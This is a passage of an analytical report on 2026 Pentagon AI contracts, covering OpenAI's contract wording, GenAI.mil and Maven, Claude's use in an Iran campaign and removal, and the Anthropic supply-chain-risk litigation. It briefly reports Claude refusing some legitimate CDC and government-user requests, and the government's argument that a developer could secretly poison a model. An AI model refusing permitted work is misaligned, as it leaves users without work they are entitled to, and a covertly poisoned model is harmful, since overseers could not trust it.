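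Several critics focus on individual words. The EFF, a digital rights group, objects to "intentionally", "deliberate" and "unconstrained", which comes from a clause on monitoring Americans' private information. The government has long maintained that it collects Americans' messages only incidentally when it spies on foreigners, so a ban on intentional surveillance might not cover that collection.

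OpenAI's contract also had a gap around purchased data. *OpenAI's Pentagon deal raises new questions about AI and mass surveillance* (Nolan, 2026) quotes Samir Jain of the Center for Democracy & Technology, who explained that agencies can lawfully buy Americans' data from brokers and have AI analyze it. Katrina Mulligan, OpenAI's head of national security partnerships, had told a questioner that the Pentagon had no legal authority to do this, but a declassified government report from 2022 describes the Pentagon doing it. The March language explicitly mentions purchased data, which addresses much of Jain's objection, but it covers only deliberate tracking.

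OpenAI and its critics also disagree about what happens if the rules change. OpenAI says the contract refers to the laws and policies on surveillance and autonomous weapons "as they exist today", so the military would have to keep to current standards even if the government later relaxed them. *Can a Contract Freeze the Law on Autonomous Weapons?* (2026) argues that the published clause describes the Pentagon's current directive on autonomous weapons but doesn't make it a term of the contract. If the Pentagon rewrote the directive, the range of lawful purposes would change with it. The wording mostly supports the critics, because it gives a date for that directive but refers elsewhere to "applicable law" and "Department policy" without one. An unpublished clause could fix the date for everything, but OpenAI hasn't produced one.

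Others doubt that the contract contains everything OpenAI has described. In The Intercept's *OpenAI on Surveillance and Autonomous Killings* (2026), Brad Carson, a former general counsel of the Army, didn't believe the contract excluded the NSA. Carson isn't neutral, since Anthropic helps fund a political group he co-founded. But Alan Rozenshtein, a former national security lawyer at the Justice Department, thought OpenAI could clear up the doubts only by releasing the contract.

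OpenAI's best reply is its safety stack, which Tillipman accepts may be the most meaningful protection available, because software can block a forbidden use before it happens. But if the stack blocks a lawful use, it conflicts with what the Pentagon wants, because Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had instructed the department in January 2026 to put "any lawful use" terms in its AI contracts and to use models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications". Altman told staff he hoped that OpenAI would have the best models, so that the government would work with it "even if our safety stack annoys them". He expected at least one rival, probably xAI, to offer the Pentagon whatever it wanted. If Altman is right, OpenAI can insist on safeguards only while its models are better than those of less careful rivals. This would give the company another reason not to pause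 alone, though not a reason to refuse a pause that also bound xAI.

The government's position has merit too. Commanders can't rely on a supplier who might switch off a model in the middle of an operation, and officials, unlike a company's executives, answer to courts and voters for how they read the law. But courts and voters can only judge the uses they know about, and classified networks hide most of them.

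### The "minimal refusal rates" clause

One of the released documents would have required OpenAI to test and refine "OpenAI Mission Models", defined as models for national security work that "have minimal refusal rates". In other words, they would rarely turn down a request. The Intercept's *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* describes a dispute over whether OpenAI ever agreed to this. (The Intercept is also suing OpenAI over copyright, as it discloses.)

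The clause appears in a version of the contract numbered P00003. OpenAI and the government both signed a separate document on February 6, 2026, which indicates that OpenAI accepted an expanded P00003 that day. The Intercept had asked only for final, executed contracts, and nothing it received was labeled "draft." A Justice Department lawyer representing the Pentagon confirmed that the document with the clause was the signed version. Hours later, after The Intercept had contacted OpenAI, the lawyer told the publication to disregard that confirmation because the Pentagon needed more time to investigate. Days later, the lawyer said that the document "was not the final version" and that the correct one would follow later.

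OpenAI says it has never agreed to such language. According to its spokesperson, Nate Evans, the Pentagon proposed the clause in an early draft, OpenAI rejected it, and the Pentagon agreed to take it out. A Pentagon spokesperson said the phrase doesn't appear in any "active" contract with OpenAI. This denial is narrower because it doesn't rule out that the phrase appeared in an earlier contract that the two sides later replaced.

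OpenAI's account is plausible. Drafts and final versions of an amendment can easily share a number, and OpenAI would be taking a large risk by lying about a document that the government has promised to release. But the Pentagon's records office cleared the document as an executed contract and its lawyer confirmed it, so The Intercept had good grounds for its first reading. The February 27 amendment has the same heading on Mission Models, but the government blacked out all of the text below it, so the amendment doesn't show whether OpenAI is right.

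Even by OpenAI's account, the Pentagon asked for a model that rarely refuses. How alarming that is depends on what the model would stop refusing. Khlaaf thought the wording probably meant "little or no safeguards". It could also have meant a model that answers ordinary military questions that the public version refuses. ChatGPT, for example, refuses to help prioritize targets for drone strikes, and a military that may lawfully carry out such strikes would find it of little use. OpenAI said in February that it would not supply models with the "guardrails off", but it hasn't published which requests its military models refuse, or how often.

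### What the redactions leave unknown

During the prototype work, the Pentagon added new items to what the companies must deliver. The government redacted the descriptions of these items, citing military secrecy and corporate confidentiality, so outsiders cannot tell how far the work has moved beyond the prototypes announced in 2025.

The rules for ending the contracts are also unclear. OpenAI says it could terminate its contract if the government broke the terms. Tillipman notes that the law that normally governs disputes over federal contracts doesn't cover other transaction agreements. Under these agreements, a company therefore has only the rights to object, suspend its service or leave that it negotiated. OpenAI hasn't published those terms or said what happens if its safety stack blocks a lawful order.

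A promise to supply the Pentagon with future models would matter most for a pause, but the passages that The Intercept quotes do not oblige any company to keep training more capable ones. The companies promise access to their best models, which they could still provide during a pause, and refinement of models for military use, which might continue if the pause permitted fine-tuning. A blacked-out deliverable could contain a stronger promise, such as a new model by a fixed date. The company might then need the Pentagon's consent, or a new law, to stop training.

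### Executives in uniform

Some ties between the companies and the military are personal. On June 13, 2025, three days before the Pentagon announced OpenAI's agreement, the Army commissioned four technology executives as part-time lieutenant colonels in its Reserve, to serve as senior advisers in a new unit named Detachment 201. The Army's *Army Launches Detachment 201* (2025) lists them as Shyam Sankar of Palantir, Andrew Bosworth of Meta, Kevin Weil of OpenAI, and Bob McGrew, a former OpenAI research chief who was advising another AI company, Thinking Machines Lab. The CDAO, not the Army, made the agreement with OpenAI, and there's no public evidence that the commissions influenced it.

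The officers have since advised the Army on ammunition supply chains, on sending software developers to combat units, and on adapting technology from self-driving cars for military robots. The Army's chief technology officer, Alex Miller, said they wanted to serve in uniform and that troops respond differently to someone who wears one. Some of the nearly two dozen people who spoke anonymously to Military.com were worried about the commissions because the officers are executives with a financial stake in companies that sell to the military.

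The Army has strict rules to prevent conflicts of interest. DefenseScoop's *Army commissions 3 more tech executives into Detachment 201* (2026) reports that the officers must file confidential financial disclosures and stay out of any matter that affects their finances. Lawyers review each task, and the law bars the officers from choosing vendors. These rules address fairly well the risk that an executive might steer a contract to an employer, but they help less with general advice. The U.S. Army credits the first group with influencing its "foundational strategies for autonomous systems", and a strategy that calls for more AI will tend to benefit the whole industry.

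Publicity about the unit overstates its links to the frontier developers. By June 2026 Weil had left OpenAI. Of the three executives who joined that month, one came from the internet company Cloudflare, one came from a venture capital firm, and one had previously worked at Facebook and Reddit. Of the unit's seven executives, only Bosworth still worked for a frontier developer, Meta, which has no prototype agreement.

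People have also moved from government to the developers. Paul Nakasone, who used to run both the NSA and Cyber Command, sits on OpenAI's board, and Mulligan worked for President Obama's National Security Council. Poulson asked OpenAI whether it had done anything to manage a possible conflict of interest over Nakasone before it won the Cyber Command work, and OpenAI did not reply. If OpenAI's board ever voted on a pause, Nakasone would have a more direct say as a director than any of the part-time lieutenant colonels.

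## How the military came to depend on the models

In January 2025 about 80,000 people at the Pentagon used generative AI, mostly through models that military laboratories had put together. By September 2026, 1.7 million of its three million staff had used commercial frontier models. Both figures come from James Mazol, a deputy to Emil Michael, quoted in Harper (2026), *GenAI.mil attracts about half a million ‘power users’*. Between those dates, the military used software containing Claude in a campaign against Iran, then moved nearly all its classified work off Claude. That removal is the best evidence so far of how much the military needs any one model, but it is weaker evidence of whether the military could manage without commercial frontier models altogether.

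### GenAI.mil

The Pentagon launched GenAI.mil in December 2025. In an email to all staff, Hegseth called it "a giant step toward mass AI adoption", according to Joint Base San Antonio. Posters around the Pentagon urged people to try it. At first it offered only a government version of Google's Gemini, but officials said Claude, ChatGPT and Grok would soon follow. ChatGPT and Grok arrived on August 31, 2026, almost nine months after the launch, and the dispute with Anthropic kept Claude out (Vincent, 2026, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon's enterprise genAI portal*).

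Usage grew quickly. DefenseScoop reported 1.1 million unique users after about two months, and Kelley (2026), in *GenAI.mil records almost 1.7M users, plans new model additions*, put the total at almost 1.7 million by early July. On September 22, Mazol still gave the total as 1.7 million, about half a million of whom seemed to use generative AI nearly every day. A day later, Graham (2026), in *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week*, reported that the Pentagon's top AI officer had given a figure of more than two million users in a single week. Mazol was probably quoting the July count, since the total can't be smaller than the number of users in one week. The arrival of ChatGPT and Grok may have brought in many new people since July.

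The average user doesn't seem to have used the portal much, at least in the early months. On May 1 the Pentagon said that 1.3 million people had generated "tens of millions of prompts" in five months. That is about three to fifteen prompts per person per month, roughly what many people send a chatbot in a day. The Pentagon also said the portal had cut many tasks "from months to days", but gave no examples. The uses the Pentagon has described are mostly office work. The military version of ChatGPT, for instance, is for document-heavy jobs in planning, policy, logistics and administration, and staff can set it up to help with repetitive chores such as travel forms.

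Officials who use the portal disagree about how good it is. Vincent (2026) spoke to several anonymously for *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*. One refuses to look at staff work that hasn't been through AI at least once, partly to make people learn. Another pays for Claude at home and says he or she gets as much done there in 20 minutes as in four hours on government systems. This official complained that GenAI.mil can't work inside an email inbox, has no interface for connecting to other software, and doesn't let users build agents.

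That last complaint is odd, because the Pentagon says its staff have built hundreds of thousands of agents on GenAI.mil. The official and the Pentagon may mean different things by "agent". The official seems to want agents that can read someone's email and act on it, which are much harder to provide than agents that answer questions from uploaded documents. If so, the Pentagon's count of agents is a poor measure of how much work it has handed over to AI.

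### The agreements of May 1, 2026

On May 1, the Pentagon announced agreements for classified work with SpaceX, OpenAI, Google, Nvidia, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle. The Department of War's *The War Department Announces Agreements with Leading AI Companies* says the companies will deploy their AI on Impact Level 6 and 7 networks "for lawful operational use". Of the four developers with prototype agreements, only Anthropic already had models in classified work, according to DefenseScoop's *DOD expands its classified AI work with 8 companies*.

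Of the eight companies, only OpenAI, Google and SpaceX (through xAI) are on Epoch AI's list of frontier developers. Microsoft, Amazon and Oracle mainly supply the cloud systems that models run on. Nvidia makes most of the chips and also releases open models, and Reflection is a startup that Nvidia backs. Michael said the Pentagon wanted both open and proprietary models, because it had learned that relying on any one partner was "irresponsible".

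When the Pentagon made the announcement, some of the companies were already on contract and others were still settling the details, a Pentagon spokesperson said in Breaking Defense's *Pentagon clears 8 tech firms to deploy their AI* (2026). The Pentagon didn't say when the models would be available or what it was paying. Troops were using models from at least two of the companies by September, when Michael described them using ChatGPT and Grok in Maven. But that month Mazol still described deployment on the secret and top secret networks mostly as a future plan, saying "we're going to proliferate frontier models" there.

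Lauren Kahn, a CSET analyst who used to work at the Pentagon, called the agreements necessary and "long overdue". Kahn argued that AI could speed up the paperwork that makes up much of the Pentagon's work, and that people learn each model's weaknesses faster when they can compare several. Kahn also wanted training against automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's answer too readily. Automation bias matters more in Maven because the system's answer may be a military target.

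### How a general model works inside Maven

Project Maven, the drone-footage program that Google left in 2018, has grown into the Maven Smart System, which Palantir builds. In May 2024 Palantir won a five-year contract to extend the system to thousands of users at five combatant commands (Albon, 2024, *Palantir wins contract to expand access to Project Maven AI tools*).

Maven combines intelligence and data from many military systems so that commanders can see it all in one place and choose targets faster. Much of its AI is narrower than Claude, such as image-recognition models that can pick out a vehicle in a photograph but can't read a report about it.

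A general language model reads and writes the text, but it has access only to the Maven data that the surrounding software supplies. In systems of this kind, an analyst types a request, such as a question about recent activity at an airfield. The software looks up relevant records that the analyst has permission to see and sends them to the model with the request. The model returns text, such as a summary, an answer or a ranked list, which the software shows to the analyst or passes to the next stage of the work.

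Under this arrangement, the data, maps and permissions stay in Palantir's software, and engineers can replace the model. Replacing it still takes work, because a new model may respond differently to the same instructions, so someone has to test every task again. On a classified network, the new model also needs approval and a place to run.

The Pentagon now uses Maven for logistics, readiness and budgeting as well as targeting (Edwards 2026, *Cameron Stanley*). Maven had about 50,000 users in January 2026 and more than 100,000 by September (Harper 2026, *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*). In March the deputy defense secretary, Steve Feinberg, ordered officials to make it a "program of record", with its own place in the budget, by the end of September. The Marine Corps began a wider rollout on October 1 (Vincent 2026, *Marine Corps moves to expand Maven Smart System account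 access*).

The clearest sign of dependence may be the number of older systems Maven has replaced. Cameron Stanley, who heads the CDAO, said it had replaced "six, eight, ten" systems for analyzing data (Croxton 2026, *Maven is becoming the Pentagon’s everything app*). Once the military has retired those systems and people have forgotten how to use them, it is hard to go back. But this is dependence on Maven, and much of what Maven does, such as putting data from different systems on one map, doesn't need a frontier model.

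### Claude in the Iran campaign

The United States began Operation Epic Fury, its campaign against Iran, around the time Hegseth announced his ban on Anthropic. Pentagon officials have confirmed the broad outline of AI's role. Stanley said in September that Maven had helped the military strike 13,000 targets in 38 days. In March, Bloomberg Government reported in its account of an interview with Stanley that the military was using Anthropic products in its operations in Iran.

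The more striking claims about Claude come from press reports. Kane and Chaudhry (2026), in *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System*, cite the Washington Post for the claim that Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, used Claude through Maven to "generate and prioritize" roughly 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. They say this was more than twice the pace at the start of the 2003 Iraq war. Jeong (2026), summarizing a BBC report for the South Korean site iNews24, describes Claude's role in Maven more mildly, as sorting and analyzing information.

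The two descriptions could refer to the same work. If Claude read intelligence reports and ranked sites by importance, someone could fairly call that either analysis or generating targets. How carefully people checked the ranking matters more, but the officials' statements don't establish that. They also don't establish how many of the 13,000 targets Claude had any part in, how often analysts rejected its suggestions, or how many mistakes got through.

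It's also hard to say how much of the speed was due to Claude. Militaries usually prepare target lists long before a campaign, so a high count on the first day partly reflects earlier planning. The number of aircraft and missiles in range and Maven's other algorithms also matter. Stanley credited Maven and "AI at scale", which covers both Claude and those other algorithms. So the 13,000 figure shows that the military relied on Maven in a real war, but we can't infer from it how the campaign would have gone if Maven had no language model.

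The timing is stronger evidence of dependence on Claude. The Post published its report on March 4, so the 38 days must have ended by about April 10. Since Stanley expected on March 17 to need more than a month just to begin the switch, Claude probably stayed in Maven for all 38 days, even though the defense secretary had publicly declared its maker a risk to national security. The Pentagon evidently preferred keeping a supplier it distrusted to changing models during a war.

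### The 30-day target for new models

Hegseth set a time limit for getting new models to the military in the AI strategy that the Department of War (2026) issued on January 9, 2026. The strategy directs the CDAO to arrange deliveries from developers in a way that "enables the latest models to be deployed within 30 days of public release", and makes this "a primary procurement criterion" for future model purchases. Hegseth explained that the Pentagon "cannot be working off models that are months or years old".

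Under the strategy, the CDAO has to make it possible for the military to field new models within 30 days of their public release, and it should favor developers who can deliver them that fast. Commanders don't have to install the models. Because the 30 days start only at public release, a company that released nothing for a year wouldn't miss the target. The military plans to keep up with the pace of development, whatever it is, but the strategy doesn't commit any developer to a particular pace. A long pause would still leave the Pentagon with the kind of old models that Hegseth said it couldn't use.

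President Trump went further in June. In the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), he told the national security agencies to make the most advanced models "broadly available" to their staff "without delay". He gave them 120 days to revise their purchasing procedures so they could adopt new models quickly from several vendors and close the gap between what the public and their own staff can use. He also told them to ensure, by contract or otherwise, that no company could switch off or degrade an AI system that troops "depend on for their missions".

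Kane and Chaudhry write that the memorandum requires new models within a month. Its public text gives no such deadline, so they may have had the January strategy in mind. A classified annex was due within 90 days and could have added one.

The Pentagon has met the target at least once. An unnamed official said the department had recently integrated a version of Gemini four days after its commercial release, according to *U.S. military wants AI dominance. Feuds and China may thwart it* (2026), a report that ChinaTechNews republished, apparently from the New York Times. But Google was already on the network, and adding a new company took far longer, as the wait for ChatGPT and Grok on GenAI.mil showed. The Pentagon also missed its own July deadline for first demonstrations of the strategy's seven priority projects, according to Kane and Chaudhry.

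The case for approving new models quickly is fairly strong. Michael pointed out that the leading model changes every month or so, and a military that took two years to approve each one, as it might with ordinary equipment, would always be using an obsolete model. A rival military that updated faster would have better tools for its planners and hackers. Older models also tend to make more mistakes, so waiting isn't necessarily safer.

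Kane and Chaudhry accept that the Pentagon needed to remove old barriers, but they think 30 days is too short for proper testing. A general-purpose model may be good at one job and unreliable at another, so testers have to check each job separately. Kane and Chaudhry cite a 2025 benchmark on which frontier models often made up facts. Models have improved considerably since then, but commanders still need to know where the latest one fails. They also argue that haste could defeat its own purpose, because troops who catch an untested model making mistakes will stop trusting it and work around it.

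Hegseth anticipated some of this but chose speed, writing that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". He may have meant "alignment" in the AI researchers' sense of getting a model to do what people intend, or he may have meant agreement between Pentagon offices. Either way, the strategy treats delay as the larger danger.

### Removing Claude

On February 27, after Anthropic refused to drop two limits on military use, Hegseth ordered the department to remove Claude within six months. A March 6 memo from Kirsten Davies, the Pentagon's chief information officer, set a 180-day limit, which would have expired on September 2. Commanders had to remove Claude from systems that included some for nuclear weapons, ballistic missile defense and cyber warfare, according to CBS News. Contractors also had to stop using Anthropic's products in their work for the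 Pentagon.

Davies could still exempt mission-critical work where there was "no viable alternative", according to Reuters' *Pentagon opens door to exempt Anthropic use beyond 6-month ramp-down, memo says* (2026). So within days of the ban, the Pentagon was planning for the possibility that it couldn't replace Claude everywhere.

Davies then issued a nearly identical memo on April 2 that restarted the 180 days and moved the deadline to September 29, according to Breaking Defense's *Air Force pushing contractors to purge Anthropic by Sept. 1* (2026). The Air Force took until May 21 to issue its own order, which was less than a page long. Its research laboratory wrote to contractors on July 9, telling them to report any use of Anthropic's products by August 1 and to remove the products by September 1.

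Contractors could have as much trouble finding Claude in their software as replacing it. Software companies often build on one another's products, so a firm might be using Claude through a supplier's supplier without knowing it. Counts of users don't include this kind of dependence. In August, within a month of the Air Force's letter, contractors heard that they could disregard it for now, according to the report that ChinaTechNews republished. It's not clear why. A federal judge in California ruled against the Pentagon's actions, but not until later that month. If the report is right, the Pentagon found it easier to remove Claude from its own systems than from its suppliers' systems.

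The work went faster inside the Pentagon. Michael said on September 10 that "about 90%" of the classified work had moved to other models, and that the work in Maven had moved "months ago". He didn't say what the percentage counted. Stanley didn't expect to start before mid-April, so the change in Maven probably took about three months or less. According to the BBC report that Jeong summarizes, the Pentagon had stopped using Anthropic's products by October 5, later than it first planned because Claude was built into several systems.

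Officials say the change did no harm. Michael said troops who had tried the newer versions of ChatGPT in Maven "liked it a lot better" than Claude, and that they found Grok much faster than either. Stan (2026) reported in *Palantir's Shyam Sankar says the Pentagon has replaced Anthropic's AI* that Shyam Sankar, Palantir's technology chief and one of the Army's part-time lieutenant colonels, said Claude had "already been replaced" with no effect on operations. Both men have reasons to say so, since Michael was defending the ban and Palantir wants customers to believe Maven works with any model. Even if they exaggerated, the Pentagon did replace a model it had used in a war a few months earlier.

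### The exception for the NSA

The NSA reportedly kept using Anthropic's Mythos, a model with strong hacking abilities. According to the August report, senior NSA officials argued that finding and fixing weaknesses in the Pentagon's systems would be much harder without it. The agency was also testing whether Mythos could break into well-protected foreign networks. One recently departed official said giving up Mythos would have been "unilateral disarmament".

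Several models were good enough to replace Claude for summarizing documents or sorting intelligence. But the NSA seems to have thought that one model was well ahead of the rest at hacking, and the government made an exception for that use even though it was trying to exclude the model's developer. This is the closest thing to evidence that part of the military depends on having the most capable model available, though it comes from officials who wanted to keep the tool. The lead may not last, because the best open-weight models follow the frontier closely in cyber capabilities.

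### What the replacement of Claude measures

The Pentagon took about seven months to drop one supplier, and it could do so because OpenAI, Google and xAI had comparable models and were willing to provide them. Nobody went back to doing the work by hand or to the systems that Maven had replaced. The episode shows that competition among developers protects the military against losing any one of them, but it is much weaker evidence of what would happen if the military lost all of them at once.

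The military may still be able to cope without language models, though with some difficulty. It planned campaigns without them until very recently, and most people on GenAI.mil had been using it for less than a year. The official who gets more done at home would hardly notice if the portal disappeared. Losing Maven would be harder, especially for a command that has reorganized its work around it, but much of Maven would keep running without a language model.

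The January strategy implies that the military needs ever newer models, but Pentagon officials seem less sure. In September, their most pressing complaint was a shortage of computing power. Mazol said that the Pentagon can't train models on classified data in commercial data centers, and wants Congress to pay for secure, government-owned ones. Stanley said the spread of AI into everything "scares me", mainly because there isn't enough capacity to run it. He wanted the Pentagon to choose models of "the right size" for each job to make them cheaper to use. For much of its work, that could well mean a smaller or older model than the newest one.

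## What happened when Anthropic kept limits on military use

The Pentagon removed Claude because Anthropic insisted on two limits instead of allowing every lawful use of the model. The Trump administration responded by trying to cut Anthropic off from the whole federal government and every military contractor. Courts have since blocked some of these penalties and upheld others. No other frontier developer seems to have openly kept a safety limit that the government told it to drop, so this dispute is the best available evidence of what a developer risks by keeping one.

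### The two limits

Much of the public evidence comes from the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), in which Judge Rita Lin set out mostly undisputed facts. By January 2026, Anthropic's rules for the Pentagon were looser than those for ordinary customers. The military could use Claude for foreign intelligence analysis, some intelligence collection, and offensive cyber operations. But the rules had always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and "lethal autonomous warfare", which roughly means letting AI select and attack people without a human decision.

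Anthropic had no technical way to enforce these limits and couldn't see what the military typed into Claude. The national security version, Claude Gov, gave each prompt a risk score, but Anthropic couldn't read the scores and the software couldn't block anything. The Pentagon seemed comfortable with this arrangement for a long time. While the limits were in force, it gave Anthropic a top secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and then the $200 million prototype agreement.

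Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, defended the limits in emails to Emil Michael, the Pentagon's research and engineering chief. Amodei thought Claude wasn't reliable enough for autonomous weapons, given the harm a mistake could do. He also worried about surveillance, writing that AI "fundamentally changes what is possible" in ways that existing law doesn't address. For example, an agency may lawfully buy location records on millions of people, but until recently it didn't have enough people to read them all. As models improve, the objection to autonomous weapons might disappear, but the objection to surveillance would get stronger.

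According to Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*, Pentagon spokesman Sean Parnell said in February that the military had "no interest" in mass surveillance of Americans, which he called illegal, or in autonomous weapons that operate without human involvement. If that was true, Anthropic's limits on these uses would have barely restricted the military in the short run, and the two sides were mainly fighting over who gets to set the limits.

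### From the January directive to the ban

The negotiations began in the fall of 2025, when the Pentagon wanted to put Claude on GenAI.mil. It told Anthropic to drop all its usage restrictions and accept a term allowing "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of the restrictions but kept the two limits.

On January 9, 2026, Hegseth made this demand a general policy. In his AI strategy, which also set the 30-day target for new models, he ordered officials to put "any lawful use" language into every Pentagon contract for AI services. The order appeared under the heading "Out with Utopian Idealism, In with Hard-Nosed Realism". From then on, Anthropic was asking for an exception to a department-wide rule, which is harder to get than a concession in one contract. The emails stayed polite, and Amodei repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

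Hegseth met Amodei on February 24. The government hasn't disputed the account given by Sarah Heck, Anthropic's head of policy. She said Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns "understandable", but told Amodei the Pentagon had many other vendors who had never raised them. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on February 27 to accept the term. If it refused, he would immediately designate it a supply-chain risk, a formal finding that a supplier's product endangers national security systems.

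Hegseth also threatened to use the Defense Production Act, a Cold War law that lets the president direct private companies' production for national defense. The Pentagon would have declared Anthropic essential to national security and compelled it to supply Claude without the limits, but Hegseth didn't follow through. Lin thought this threat contradicted the designation, since a company can hardly be both essential to national security and a danger to it. The two threats make more sense together if Hegseth's aim was control, which he could get by either dictating the terms of supply or replacing the supplier. But that explanation doesn't help the government much in court, where it had to show a security risk.

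Amodei refused publicly on February 26. He wrote that the Pentagon, not private companies, makes military decisions, but that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" give it the access it wanted.

The next afternoon, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, but gave agencies such as the Pentagon up to six months to phase it out. He threatened "major civil and criminal consequences" if the company didn't help with the transition. A little over an hour later, Hegseth announced the designation and added that no contractor, supplier or partner of the military "may conduct any commercial activity with Anthropic". Read literally, this would have stopped Amazon, which provides cloud services to both the military and Anthropic, from doing any business with Anthropic.

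Hegseth signed the formal designation on March 3, and Anthropic received the letter on March 4. That morning, Michael emailed Amodei about the latest contract draft and said "I think we are very close here".

### The Pentagon's case

The Pentagon argues that a supplier must not have a veto over lawful military operations. This is partly a question of who answers to voters, but it is also a practical problem, because the two limits are unclear in borderline cases. For example, someone has to decide whether a system counts as autonomous if it picks targets and gives a human two seconds to approve them, and the Pentagon didn't want Anthropic to make that decision.

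As an example, Michael told the court that at a meeting on December 4, 2025, Anthropic's leaders said the Pentagon would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to one of its limits. Anthropic may have meant to offer flexibility, but an officer in the middle of a missile attack can't wait for a supplier to answer. Michael also complained that an Anthropic executive had asked a contractor about Claude's use in a military operation. Amodei had told the Pentagon before the ban that Anthropic didn't object to that use, but the Pentagon saw the question itself as a warning sign.

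The other part of the case is about training, where Anthropic decides what Claude will refuse to do. Nobody can fully inspect the result. In 2025, Claude refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was using the ordinary commercial version. Anthropic fixed the problem, and there's no evidence that anyone at the agency suspected malice, but the incident showed that a developer's restrictions can interfere with a legitimate government task. The government's lawyers argued that Anthropic could go further and secretly "poison" a future version of Claude to reflect its own moral views.

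Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank allied with Trump, put the argument more moderately. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (Thayer, 2026), he accepted that a company may criticize the government and turn down its business. He objected to a supplier taking on critical work and then keeping control over lawful uses, because this leaves the military unsure what it can rely on.

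These are good reasons for the Pentagon to buy from someone else, and Anthropic never claimed a right to its business. They are weaker reasons to stop the housing finance regulator from using Claude, or a defense contractor from using it for unrelated civilian work.

### Anthropic's case

Anthropic argued that the law targets hostile interference, such as a supplier hiding malicious code in its product. Anthropic had stated its limits openly in a contract and offered to leave if the Pentagon didn't like them. A commentator at Lawfare, a site about national security law, similarly argued that Congress was targeting threats from foreign adversaries when it wrote one of the laws Hegseth used.

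On March 17 Michael told the court that Anthropic was reasonably likely to alter or switch off Claude before or during an operation. Anthropic had a strong technical answer. Once it hands over a model for use on the Pentagon's systems, it can't reach the model to change it or shut it down. It also can't patch Claude like ordinary software, so it has to train a new model, which the Pentagon and its cloud providers test before anyone uses it. A week after making the claim, Michael filed another declaration that left it out, and the government's lawyers eventually said that real-time access wasn't the Pentagon's "true concern".

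The remaining fear, of a malicious update, applies to any AI supplier. If anything, OpenAI has more control than Anthropic did, because it can update the safety software around its military models. The important difference is that OpenAI accepted military use of its models for "all lawful purposes".

Anthropic's third argument was that the government had punished it for speaking in public. Amodei had written an essay in January about the dangers of AI in surveillance and weapons, and discussed them with the New York Times in February. In the memo justifying the designation, Michael wrote that the risk had grown partly because Anthropic was behaving in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press". Trump and Hegseth attacked the company's ideology in their posts.

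The government replied that it would have made the same decision if Anthropic had refused quietly. That's possible, since the Pentagon clearly cared a lot about the contract term. But a quiet refusal would more likely have led to a canceled contract than to a ban on business with every defense contractor.

### The California ruling

Hegseth relied on two laws, and Anthropic had to challenge his use of them in different courts. One, from 2010, lets the defense secretary exclude risky suppliers from sensitive national security systems. Anthropic challenged its designation under that law, along with Trump's and Hegseth's wider bans, before Lin in San Francisco. The other is the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, under which an excluded company must go directly to the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, within 60 days, as Hickey (2026) explains in *Anthropic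 Challenges the Pentagon's Supply Chain Risk Determination*. Anthropic filed both cases on March 9.

On March 26, Lin blocked the measures challenged in her court, and on August 27 she ruled against the government. Under the 2010 law, a supply-chain risk is the risk that "an adversary" may sabotage a system, "maliciously introduce unwanted function", or otherwise subvert it. Lin read this as covering "covert acts or hacks, not overt, public positions regarding contract terms". She found no reason to suspect that Anthropic would secretly sabotage anything.

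She also found that the Pentagon had skipped steps the law requires. Hegseth had to explain to Congress which milder measures he had considered, but he didn't. Pentagon rules require the intelligence under secretary to assess the risk, but Michael wrote the assessment instead, while he was also negotiating the contract. He finished his memo only one business day after Hegseth had already announced the result.

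Lin held that the government had violated the Constitution by retaliating against Anthropic for protected speech and by denying it a fair chance to respond. Anthropic lost one claim, that Trump had exceeded his constitutional powers. The government conceded that Hegseth had no legal basis for the ban on all commercial activity with Anthropic, but it never withdrew the ban.

Lin stressed that the Pentagon could choose any AI supplier it liked and could lawfully end its contracts with Anthropic. So even under the ruling most favorable to Anthropic, a developer that keeps limits on military use can lose its military work and is protected only from the much larger punishment.

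### The D.C. Circuit ruling

The D.C. Circuit was more sympathetic to the Pentagon from the start. On April 8, three judges refused to suspend the designation under the 2018 law while they considered the case. According to MeriTalk, a government technology news site, they weighed "a relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against having judges manage how the military gets vital AI during a war. *Anthropic Files Protective Appeal Of Pentagon Designation* (Foretek, 2026) reported that the Pentagon reaffirmed the designation on June 3 and that Anthropic filed a second petition to challenge that decision.

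The same D.C. Circuit judges decided both petitions together on September 25 in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, upheld the designation. According to *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* (Stanciuc, 2026), they held that the Pentagon "had ample support" for treating the continued use of Claude as a national security risk. They also noted that the restrictions Anthropic builds into Claude had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked, and that a dispute had arisen over whether the contract allowed Claude's use in an overseas operation.

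Katsas and Rao rejected the free speech claim because they thought the Pentagon had acted over a contract term it considered essential, not over Anthropic's support for more AI regulation. They also found that Anthropic had received prompt notice and a fair chance to contest the decision. Katsas wrote that "it is the President and the Secretary of War who must determine" how to balance the risks.

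The courts split partly because they were applying different laws. The 2018 law covers the risk that "any person" may sabotage or "otherwise manipulate" a product, so the government doesn't have to show that the supplier is an adversary. Training a model to refuse certain tasks fits the word "manipulate" better than "subvert". But the judges also disagreed on questions that the wording of the laws can't settle. Lin thought the security rationale was a pretext, while the D.C. Circuit majority accepted it as stated. They also drew opposite conclusions from much the same events on the speech claim, which didn't depend on either law's definition.

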